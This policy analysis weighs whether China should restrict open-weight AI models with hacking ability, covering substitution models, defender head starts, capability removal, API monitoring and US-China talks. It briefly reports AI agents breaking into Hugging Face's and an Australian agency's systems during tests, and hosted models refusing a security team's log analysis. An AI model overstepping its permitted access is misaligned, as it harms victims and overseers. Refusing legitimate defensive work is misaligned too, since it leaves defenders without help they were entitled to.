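| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | The policy's total value to society |
| t | Time since the decision, in years |
| b(t) | Yearly benefits such as privacy, competition and local control |
| H(t) | Expected yearly cyber harm, after subtracting what defenders prevent |
| ρ | The discount rate, which makes distant harms and benefits count for less |
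| I | A one-off cost, mainly for losing the ability to recall the model |

The amount of cyber harm depends on three groups. Skilled attackers look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders reduce the harm, and they can look for substitutes too.

If skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, they wait 1/λ years on average. In the simplest version of the model, the share of their harm that happens despite withholding is

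λ / (λ + ρ).

The faster they find a substitute, the closer this share gets to 100%.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a strong hacking model would let skilled attackers do 10 units of harm a year and opportunists 2. Defenders with the weights would prevent 4 more units a year than they could with hosted access, and openness would bring 2 units a year of other benefits. Losing the ability to recall the model would be a one-time loss of 2 units. With a discount rate of 0.5, a constant 1 unit a year adds up to 2 units in total.

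If skilled attackers never find a substitute, withholding the model prevents all 20 units of their harm. If they take six months on average to find one, λ is 2, so 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80% of the harm happens anyway and withholding prevents 4 units.

| Effect of withholding the weights | No substitute | Substitute six months away |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by skilled attackers prevented | +20 | +4 |
| Harm by opportunists prevented | +4 | +4 |
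| One-off cost avoided | +2 | +2 |
| Protection by defenders lost | −8 | −8 |
| Other benefits lost | −4 | −4 |
| **Net effect** | **+14** | **−2** |

With these numbers, withholding is worthwhile only if skilled attackers would wait more than about ten months on average.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The harm that opportunists could do matters at least as much as the wait for a substitute. If they could do 4 units of harm a year rather than 2, withholding would again be worthwhile in the six-month case, by 2 units.

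Commey tested 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Permanent hosted access was the best policy in 18% of them, and open weights with safeguards in 44%. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest. How quickly skilled attackers found substitutes mattered less. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the figure for hosted access to 32%. Nobody has yet measured the most important inputs, so the model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging any release.

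The worked example also assumes that only skilled attackers benefit from the substitute. If the substitute is a rival's open-weight model, opportunists and defenders get it on the same day as skilled attackers, and nobody can recall that model either. Each value in the table then shrinks to a fifth of its "no substitute" value, so withholding still helps, but much less, with a net effect of +2.8. In this example, withholding does net harm only if attackers get a substitute well before defenders do.

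### Who would wait, and for how long?

Because Chinese companies supply nearly all up-to-date open models, a rule that binds all of them would delay hackers' access for longer than one company's decision to hold back. Hackers can wait for Z.ai if only Moonshot holds back, but if every Chinese developer has to, the next open substitute must come from another country. Nvidia and other companies are already working to expand access to open models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

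Building a substitute also takes less computing power every year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years.

The delay would probably differ a great deal between attackers:

| Attacker | Likeliest substitute | Probable delay |
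|---|---|---|
| Hackers working for the Chinese state | The withheld model itself, if their agencies can get it | Little or none |
| Other capable states | Their own models, or stolen ones | Short |
| Organised criminals | Hosted models used through false accounts, or a foreign open model | Months |
| Amateurs | A foreign open model | Months, perhaps longer |

The first row matters because many of the hackers known to use Chinese models work for or with the Chinese state. Commey treats an adversary that already has an equivalent model as a special case. In that case, withholding the model doesn't hinder the adversary, so it is justified only if it prevents enough harm from other attackers to outweigh the protection defenders lose. For example, a Taiwanese ministry could be worse off if Beijing withheld a model from the public but gave it to its own hackers.

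R Street's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Chinese restrictions would mostly determine who can use it easily. But making hacking harder for people with little skill or money has some value, especially if there are many of them.

Earlier models would stay public, so a restriction could withhold only the improvement in later ones, and users may be able to get part of that improvement in other ways. Security researcher Bruce Schneier said in June that smaller open models could match Mythos with more sophisticated prompting, according to the WIRED article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. Government tests that summer found open models well behind at building exploits, but AISI says its own tests probably underestimate these models slightly because it made no special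 effort to get the most out of them.

China's new procedures have delayed very little so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the October draft, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

### A head start for defenders

Regulators could require a period of early access for defenders before publication. This helps only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this, where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of the head start in years:

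μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's illustrative figure for the average time defenders need to install fixes is just under five months. If that holds and attackers take six months on average to find a substitute, Z.ai's head start of at most 17 days for GLM-5.3 would give a typical defender about a 10% chance of finishing in time. A six-month head start would raise the chance to 50%, and an unlimited one to only 56%, because attackers often find a substitute first. Regulators could therefore do more by helping organisations install fixes quickly than by extending a head start beyond a few months.

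### Could a model stay inside China?

Options discussed in China this summer included keeping the most capable future models "domestic only", according to Gradient Flow. If this meant posting the weights only on a Chinese download site, the restriction would fail almost at once, because one person could upload a copy abroad. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

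Giving the weights only to approved Chinese organisations would work better, depending on how many there were. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. Not every leak would reach the public, since a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself.

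Chinese officials seem to take leaks seriously. They discussed making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak proprietary AI technology, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). That might deter employees of Chinese companies but would hardly deter foreign spies.

Critics of software export controls often point to encryption. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but knowledge of it spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models raise the same problem. The comparison is weaker for unpublished models. A programmer could rebuild an encryption method from a description, but someone who wants an unpublished model's capabilities has to steal its weights or pay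 to train a new model.

Limiting a hosted service to one country is also hard. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). China's identity checks might make such limits easier for a Chinese company to enforce.

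Even a perfectly enforced domestic-only rule would deny the newest models to the foreign organisations that groups such as Vapor Panda attack, but perhaps not to the groups themselves.

### Can users restore what a developer removes?

Developers can remove hacking skills from a model before release, as Moonshot partly did, and still make the rest of the model available to everyone. But users can train a published model further, and current evidence suggests that removing a skill delays its return but doesn't make it impossible.

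Filtering the training data is harder to undo than patching a finished model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without medical text needed 1.5 to 13 times as much new material as a patched model to regain the knowledge, depending on how finely the researchers had filtered the text. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during the main training, in addition to filtering, more than doubled resistance to retraining.

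It is unclear how well these results apply to hacking. The models in the medical comparison had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that related knowledge may let a model learn a missing skill quickly, even if it has never seen the harmful material. A low test score just after removal can mean that the model still has the skill but no longer shows it, according to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower hacking score therefore doesn't indicate how long the reduction will last.

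Until someone posts a restored copy, removal should still hold back opportunists, who are unlikely to retrain a model with trillions of parameters. Removal also makes the model less useful to defenders. The developer could address this by producing two versions, a full one for approved defenders and a reduced one for the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to get both from a single training run, with results close to those of separately filtered models. The developer would then have to keep the full version from leaking.

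### Access only through an API

API access lets a developer ban attackers it detects. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Monitoring therefore stopped the campaign only after it had done some damage. A Chinese company might also be reluctant to ban hackers who work for its own government.

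Foreign defenders would depend on the provider's judgement and goodwill. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when an AI agent from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. Its security team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records, which involved stolen credentials, away from outside companies.

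Commey cautions that this was a single case with no controlled comparison. It doesn't prove that defenders generally need open weights, and a hosted provider could set up emergency access for verified security teams. But a foreign bank that used a Chinese API to search its software for flaws would reveal those flaws to the provider.

### Who would bear the cost?

Defenders with little money would lose more than large companies, which can often get access to restricted American models. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, made a similar point about the American restrictions in June. He said in the WIRED article that the question is whether a restriction meaningfully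 reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer".

If Chinese developers closed their best models, researchers would lose access to the weights too. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on making models more transparent, requires them. Outsiders could also no longer check what those models can do without their safeguards.

Chinese restrictions could do the most harm to countries that have no leading AI developer. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning. Chinese open weights protect against another cut-off, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers. Training at the frontier costs billions of dollars, whereas Woodward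 and Rogoyski estimate that the infrastructure to run open-weight models for sensitive government work costs tens to low hundreds of millions.

Some rich democracies already depend on these models. Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-supported model that was Japan's largest when it came out in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. If Beijing withheld new weights, Rakuten could keep its current model but would need another base for the next one.

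These drawbacks would be much smaller if China restricted only the few most capable models. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need the best model available. Hugging Face's team managed with GLM-5.2, which was well behind the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of model weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the hardware to run them. That would preserve today's level of defence whatever Beijing decides, but that level would become less adequate as attackers got better models.

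## What has the US done that could influence Chinese rules?

The clearest sign of US influence on China's proposed AI rules is the computing threshold in Announcement 48, 10^26 operations, which is the same as in earlier US rules. In 2026 the US government also restricted two American models over their hacking ability, opened an AI dialogue with China, published tests of Chinese models and tightened chip controls. There is no public evidence that any of this caused a Chinese decision about releases, though some of it probably affected the timing or wording.

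A Chinese action that comes soon after an American one is only weak evidence of US influence, because one government or the other acted on AI nearly every month that year. Better evidence would be a Chinese official citing the American action, a Chinese text that resembles it, or a decision that Beijing had no reason of its own to make.

| Channel | How it could work | Best evidence of an effect by early December |
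|---|---|---|
| Example | Beijing copies an American control, or points to it as justification | The shared computing threshold |
| Dialogue | Officials compare tests and warn each other of incidents | An agreement to keep talking, with no known effect on a rule |
| Evidence | Published tests worry Chinese officials or embarrass a company | Moonshot weakened its next model's hacking skills, though it may have had other reasons |
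| Pressure | Beijing adopts controls to retaliate, to bargain or to avoid sanctions | Past cases of Chinese retaliation, but none involving AI safety |

### The June order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. FDD, a Washington think tank, says Anthropic skipped the voluntary testing period. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government for weeks to test the safeguards. Both accounts could be true if that work took place outside the new scheme.

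On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic the same day, saying the company would now need a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

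Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details that outsiders could check.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff.

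### Did Beijing copy the order?

There is a reasonable case that the American order in June influenced China. MOFCOM's talks with AI companies about foreign access also began that month, and FDD describes the controls they discussed as "mirroring" the order. Chinese trade officials knew about the order. A weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre reported it on 22 June and reported its withdrawal on 6 July. In October, according to the text that ITHome reprinted, MOFCOM said that all major economies already had some export controls on AI, biomedicine and solar technology, and that China had drawn on "common international practice". The ministry did not name the United States or the June order.

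But reports give only the month the talks began, June, so the talks may have started before the order. MOFCOM also published its draft three and a half months after Washington withdrew the order, and it would have had little reason to do that if it were only copying or responding to the order.

Beijing also had its own reasons, several of which predate the US order. ChinaTalk thinks the October draft turns the lesson of Meta's deal for Manus, signed in December 2025, into a rule. FDD notes that China also introduced new regulations on outbound investment and export controls in June. A Chinese law professor proposed export controls on frontier AI at a court roundtable in May, a month before the order.

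The texts are the best evidence of whether the Chinese ministry copied the June order, because a copy would probably have kept the order's main features. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lets readers compare the order with the Chinese draft and the Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion rule.

| | US Diffusion rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
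|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a threshold | Two named Anthropic models | Any model that meets one of several tests |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | None | 10^26 operations, as one of the tests |
| What counts as an export? | Transferring the weights | Transferring the model or giving a foreigner access to it, even through an API | Transferring the weights or other core technology, but not API access |
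| Open weights | Exempt | Not affected, since both models are closed | Covered, with a promised automatic licence |

MOFCOM's draft resembles the abandoned Diffusion rule much more than the June order. Its most revealing difference from the June order is its treatment of APIs. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and that the June order departed from this advice without explanation. MOFCOM's draft follows the earlier advice. MOFCOM may also have learned from the June order to avoid limiting API access, since Anthropic's shutdown showed how much disruption such a limit can cause.

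The shared threshold is evidence that MOFCOM borrowed from the US, but MOFCOM gave up little by adopting it, since no published Chinese model had reached it. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, which the largest Chinese training runs had already passed. MOFCOM therefore chose the foreign threshold that Chinese companies could most easily stay below, then added a parameter limit that has no American counterpart. It seems to have used the American number mainly to make the draft look normal.

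Beijing probably acted for its own reasons and used American rules to help draft and justify its own. The June order may still have helped, because it made hacking ability an accepted reason for a government to restrict a commercial model. After that, Washington could hardly object when China gave the same reason.

The order also gave Beijing a stronger reason to keep Chinese models open. The Stimson Center argues that the order showed foreign countries that Washington could cut off their access at will, which might lead them to choose Chinese AI. FDD usually favours tighter controls on China, but it also complains that American "whiplash" has driven more companies to Chinese models. As more customers switch, Beijing would lose more by closing those models.

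### Three summits and a dialogue

Dialogue could influence Chinese rules more directly. China still has no agreed test for an AI model's hacking skill. If American officials explained how they measure it, Chinese officials could adapt the method for export licences or chatbot registration.

The two leaders first agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that both governments then gave the subject to their trade negotiators, who already met often, and predicts that the talks will focus more on export controls and the governance of models. This puts the dialogue closer to MOFCOM, which writes the export rules, than to the CAC and TC260, which would have to write any safety test for chatbots.

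On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi arrived in Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

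Both governments published accounts of the outcome, and these agree on the basic facts. The American side of the table comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and from Bessent's later remarks. The Chinese side comes from foreign ministry statements reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

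| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed, without defining an incident | Agreed, also without a definition |
| Testing models before release | Expected, according to Bessent | Absent from the public summary |

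The different names probably don't matter much. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected his wording. The omission of testing matters more, because testing is the part of the dialogue most likely to affect Chinese rules. In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either government to test anything or to stop a release.

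The White House has also limited what the dialogue can lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Beijing would therefore find it hard to present a limit on Chinese releases as its part of a deal with the US.

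### Did the November round take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. They had given no date for one as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later for about an hour. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have held an exchange there or counted the leaders' conversation as the November round.

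Accounts of what Xi and Trump agreed on AI differ. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but Xinhua's account doesn't include that commitment. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't define them, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent used the phrase.

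None of these accounts mentions an exchange of testing practices or limits on releasing models. If the round did take place, it produced nothing public that a Chinese regulator could use. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the dialogue, but the two governments have not said publicly who would staff it, what each side would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Earlier lines of communication have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

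Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. Some events from 2026 would be hard to fit into that description:

- In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. The model was American, but neither the United States nor China was the victim.
- In October CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China had used DeepSeek's models against more than 200 organisations. The models were Chinese, so Beijing would have had to warn Washington about hackers who may work for the Chinese state.
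- Someone could download a Chinese model and attack a hospital with it. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government might know which model the attacker had used.

For open-weight models, the channel would therefore be most useful for letting a victim's government tell Beijing what a Chinese model had done. A private warning might persuade officials to delay the next release, and they could act on it without seeming to give in to public criticism. But the channel is too new to have affected any known decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that companies have no role in it, although they would usually be the first to notice an incident.

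No evidence links the dialogue to the October export draft either. MOFCOM published the draft three weeks after the Washington summit and said it favoured talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and loss of control over AI. But it had been consulting companies since June, and said it had asked research institutes and industry groups for detailed assessments before publishing the draft. The dialogue may have influenced how MOFCOM presented the draft, but it came too late to affect its design much.

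### Published tests of Chinese models

American and British government institutes tested the hacking skills of several leading Chinese models in 2026 and published the results. This could influence Chinese rules even if Chinese officials didn't trust the testers. The results show officials what a model can do once its weights are public, and anyone with the weights can check the findings. The results also give foreign customers a reason to ask a Chinese company about its safeguards.

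Kimi K3 was a rare test of this channel because the two institutes published their assessment before the weights were available. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July. The assessment came out a few days before that date and showed that the model was poorly safeguarded. Moonshot still released the weights, and Chinese officials did not prevent it.

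That result does not mean the channel failed completely. The institutes also found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models, so Chinese officials could fairly have concluded that it was safe enough to release. The tests did not affect China's rules, but the bad publicity may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to weaken its next model's hacking skills. The company could also have made that decision without any government's test.

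The timing of the institutes' Kimi K3 assessment was also bad, whether by chance or through poor coordination. That week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Bessent threatened sanctions. A Chinese official could easily have taken the assessment for part of the same campaign. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, in a statement Georgetown's CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry boasted that some Chinese models already had "world-leading capabilities" and did not mention hacking.

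American companies have probably done more than the US government to make Chinese officials worry about AI hacking. The best-documented case of American influence on Chinese thinking about cyber risk is the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which named two American models. He was responding to what the models could do, and he did not call for limits on Chinese releases.

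### Chip controls

American pressure on Chinese AI has mostly aimed to slow China's progress by limiting its access to chips, and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Neither aim involves asking Beijing to keep companies from releasing dangerous models.

Bessent said the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence in November was Nvidia's H200, and that they had ordered few of them. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Chinese ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

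This pressure can change what Chinese companies release even if China's rules stay the same. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule. Chip controls may give defenders more time by delaying models that hackers could use. But they reduce all of a model's abilities, including useful ones, and a company that finishes its model late can still publish the weights.

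Chip controls may even encourage open releases, because a developer needs fewer chips when others can run the model on their own hardware. If Washington wanted Chinese developers to keep their best models behind an API, where they can ban hackers, it would have to accept that those developers need chips to run the service.

Chinese companies have also adapted to the shortage of computing power, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The same report says that chip controls and blacklisting now trouble China more than tariffs do. Easing them is therefore something Washington could offer Beijing, at least in principle. But Trump said on 20 November that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).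 He also conceded that China would develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones.

### The dispute over distillation

In July, distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, became the main public dispute over AI. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models secretly and on a large scale. Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". American companies need a licence to sell controlled technology to firms on that list. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

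Some American experts doubt that distillation explains how good Chinese models have become. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks distillation's importance is exaggerated and declining.

MOFCOM denied the accusations both times, and argued that distillation is a normal practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too. In its reply to the September accusation, translated as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but also offered to discuss the matter in the planned dialogue. Bessent and He met eleven days later, so the dispute did not stop the talks.

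This dispute is hard to link to any Chinese limit on models' hacking ability. Moonshot, the main target of the July accusations, later weakened its model's hacking skills, but that did not address the charge of copying. A Chinese company that wanted to avoid sanctions would do better to stop using American models' outputs. The dispute more likely affected how China protects its own technology. According to FDD, MOFCOM's summer talks covered tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, though the October draft still leaves foreigners free to use those models through an API.

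### How pressure could speed up Chinese controls

China has answered American measures with export controls before. In 2020 it added algorithms to its export control catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. In August 2026 China restricted drone exports to the United States, and its commerce ministry called this a response to recent American restrictions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

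If Washington sanctioned Moonshot or DeepSeek, Beijing could respond in kind by finishing the AI export rules early or by removing the automatic licence for open releases. American start-ups that rely on Chinese models would lose access to new ones. Such a rule might incidentally reduce hacking, but Beijing would design it to hurt American companies and could withdraw it as part of a trade deal. It might also exempt dangerous models with little commercial value.

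MOFCOM says the October draft targets no country. The denial is somewhat credible because the ministry had openly said it was retaliating over drones two months earlier. But the two governments had just extended their trade truce, so MOFCOM also had a reason to avoid sounding hostile.

### How pressure could make controls look like a concession

Public pressure could also make it harder for Chinese officials to restrict open models. Every three to five months, leading American AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models, according to a source close to the administration whom Uren cites. A Chinese ban would remove those companies' cheapest competitors, so any official in Beijing who proposed one could be accused of helping OpenAI and Anthropic.

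MOFCOM has made it harder for itself to restrict open models by using them to criticise US policy. In July it cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models. In September it cited the openness of Chinese models as proof of American double standards. Five weeks later it proposed controls on AI exports but promised automatic licences for open releases. The economic benefits of openness are enough to explain that promise, but restricting open models so soon after these statements would also have embarrassed the ministry.

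Chinese officials can make a restriction politically easier by giving other reasons for it, as MOFCOM did in October when it cited international practice and human control of AI. American officials could help by discussing hacking separately from their complaints about competition, but Bessent combined the two after the Shenzhen summit, when he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If officials in Beijing share this view, they have little reason to expect better access to chips in return for restricting their own models.

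## Should the US engage Chinese regulators on these risks?

The United States should probably talk to Chinese regulators about AI hacking, mainly about how to test models and fix the software flaws they find. It should not offer chips in return or expect a binding promise. Even strong American critics of engagement accept some dialogue, so most of the argument is about what to discuss and offer.

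Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls for narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that technical experts meet regularly to exchange information without bargaining. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, that the two governments discuss the pace of AI development itself.

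The sceptics include Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends keeping any dialogue narrow while tightening chip controls as far as possible. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking without signing anything. None of the six recommendations about Chinese AI in Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) involves talking to Beijing.

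### What American law cannot reach

A downloadable Chinese model affects American networks regardless of American law. Congress could forbid American companies to use it, but foreign hackers would ignore the ban. Blocking a download site doesn't stop models from spreading either. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) that China blocks Hugging Face, yet many of the models people download there are Chinese. Only the developer or the Chinese government can hold back a Chinese model before publication.

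Remler wants the United States to rely instead on its own tests and its allies. He proposes that the Commerce Department assess each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that the State Department meet a core group of allies every month. By June the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out. Government testers were faster in July, when they assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were public. These tests need no Chinese cooperation, so Washington should run them whether or not it talks to Beijing. However, it can use them only to warn defenders about a release, not to delay it.

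Both countries also face attackers whom neither government controls. Singer argues that people can misuse a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. McGuire agrees that the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, though his example is biological weapons rather than hacking.

### A government that also hacks

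The Chinese government is itself a major source of cyberattacks on the United States. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose 150% in 2024, and lists breaches at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecoms companies. Remler argues that the worst risks of Chinese AI come from China's political system, because no Chinese company can refuse the Communist Party's requests for help.

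This is a good reason not to expect AI rules to limit state hacking, but it doesn't rule out cooperation against criminals. A Chinese rule that kept a strong model from extortion gangs could help American hospitals even if Chinese spies had a copy. State hacking does limit what Washington can safely share, because American officials would have to assume that Chinese spies might learn of any unpatched flaw they described to a Chinese agency.

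McGuire also thinks Beijing worries much more about falling behind the United States than about non-state attackers, and will therefore refuse any limit that slows it down. This related argument is harder to answer, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. MOFCOM named non-state actors as a reason for its October draft export rules, but it also promised automatic licences for open releases. Chinese officials seem willing to act on the risk when they have to give up little to do so.

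### Advice while the rules are unfinished

Foreign advice can probably have the most effect while Chinese officials are still writing the rules. MOFCOM's export catalogue is still a draft, and TC260 has not finished its standard for grading AI risks. Loke and Casper warn that if each country makes its rules in isolation, the rules will be much harder to align later. The US could also suggest fixes for obvious gaps. For example, MOFCOM's limits on model size and training would miss GLM-5.3, the best Chinese open model at building exploits.

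Sheehan and Singer think Beijing hopes to manage AI risks mostly through technical standards and model tests, to avoid heavier regulation. If they are right, the design of the tests will largely determine which models companies may publish. The science of measuring these risks is immature everywhere, and many Chinese companies have little practice at it. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited by Jewish World Review.

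*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) offers an encouraging precedent from biology. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies to try to protect them from HIV. The Chinese government first praised the work, then punished him. After international bodies urged China to adopt stronger ethical standards, it outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes, required central approval for research on human gene editing and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now resemble Western ones, at least on paper.

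The gene-editing case shows that China sometimes adopts foreign standards, but the conditions for doing so were unusually good. A scandal had embarrassed the government, and it gave up little by adopting the new rules. By contrast, China would lose foreign customers and influence if it restricted open models.

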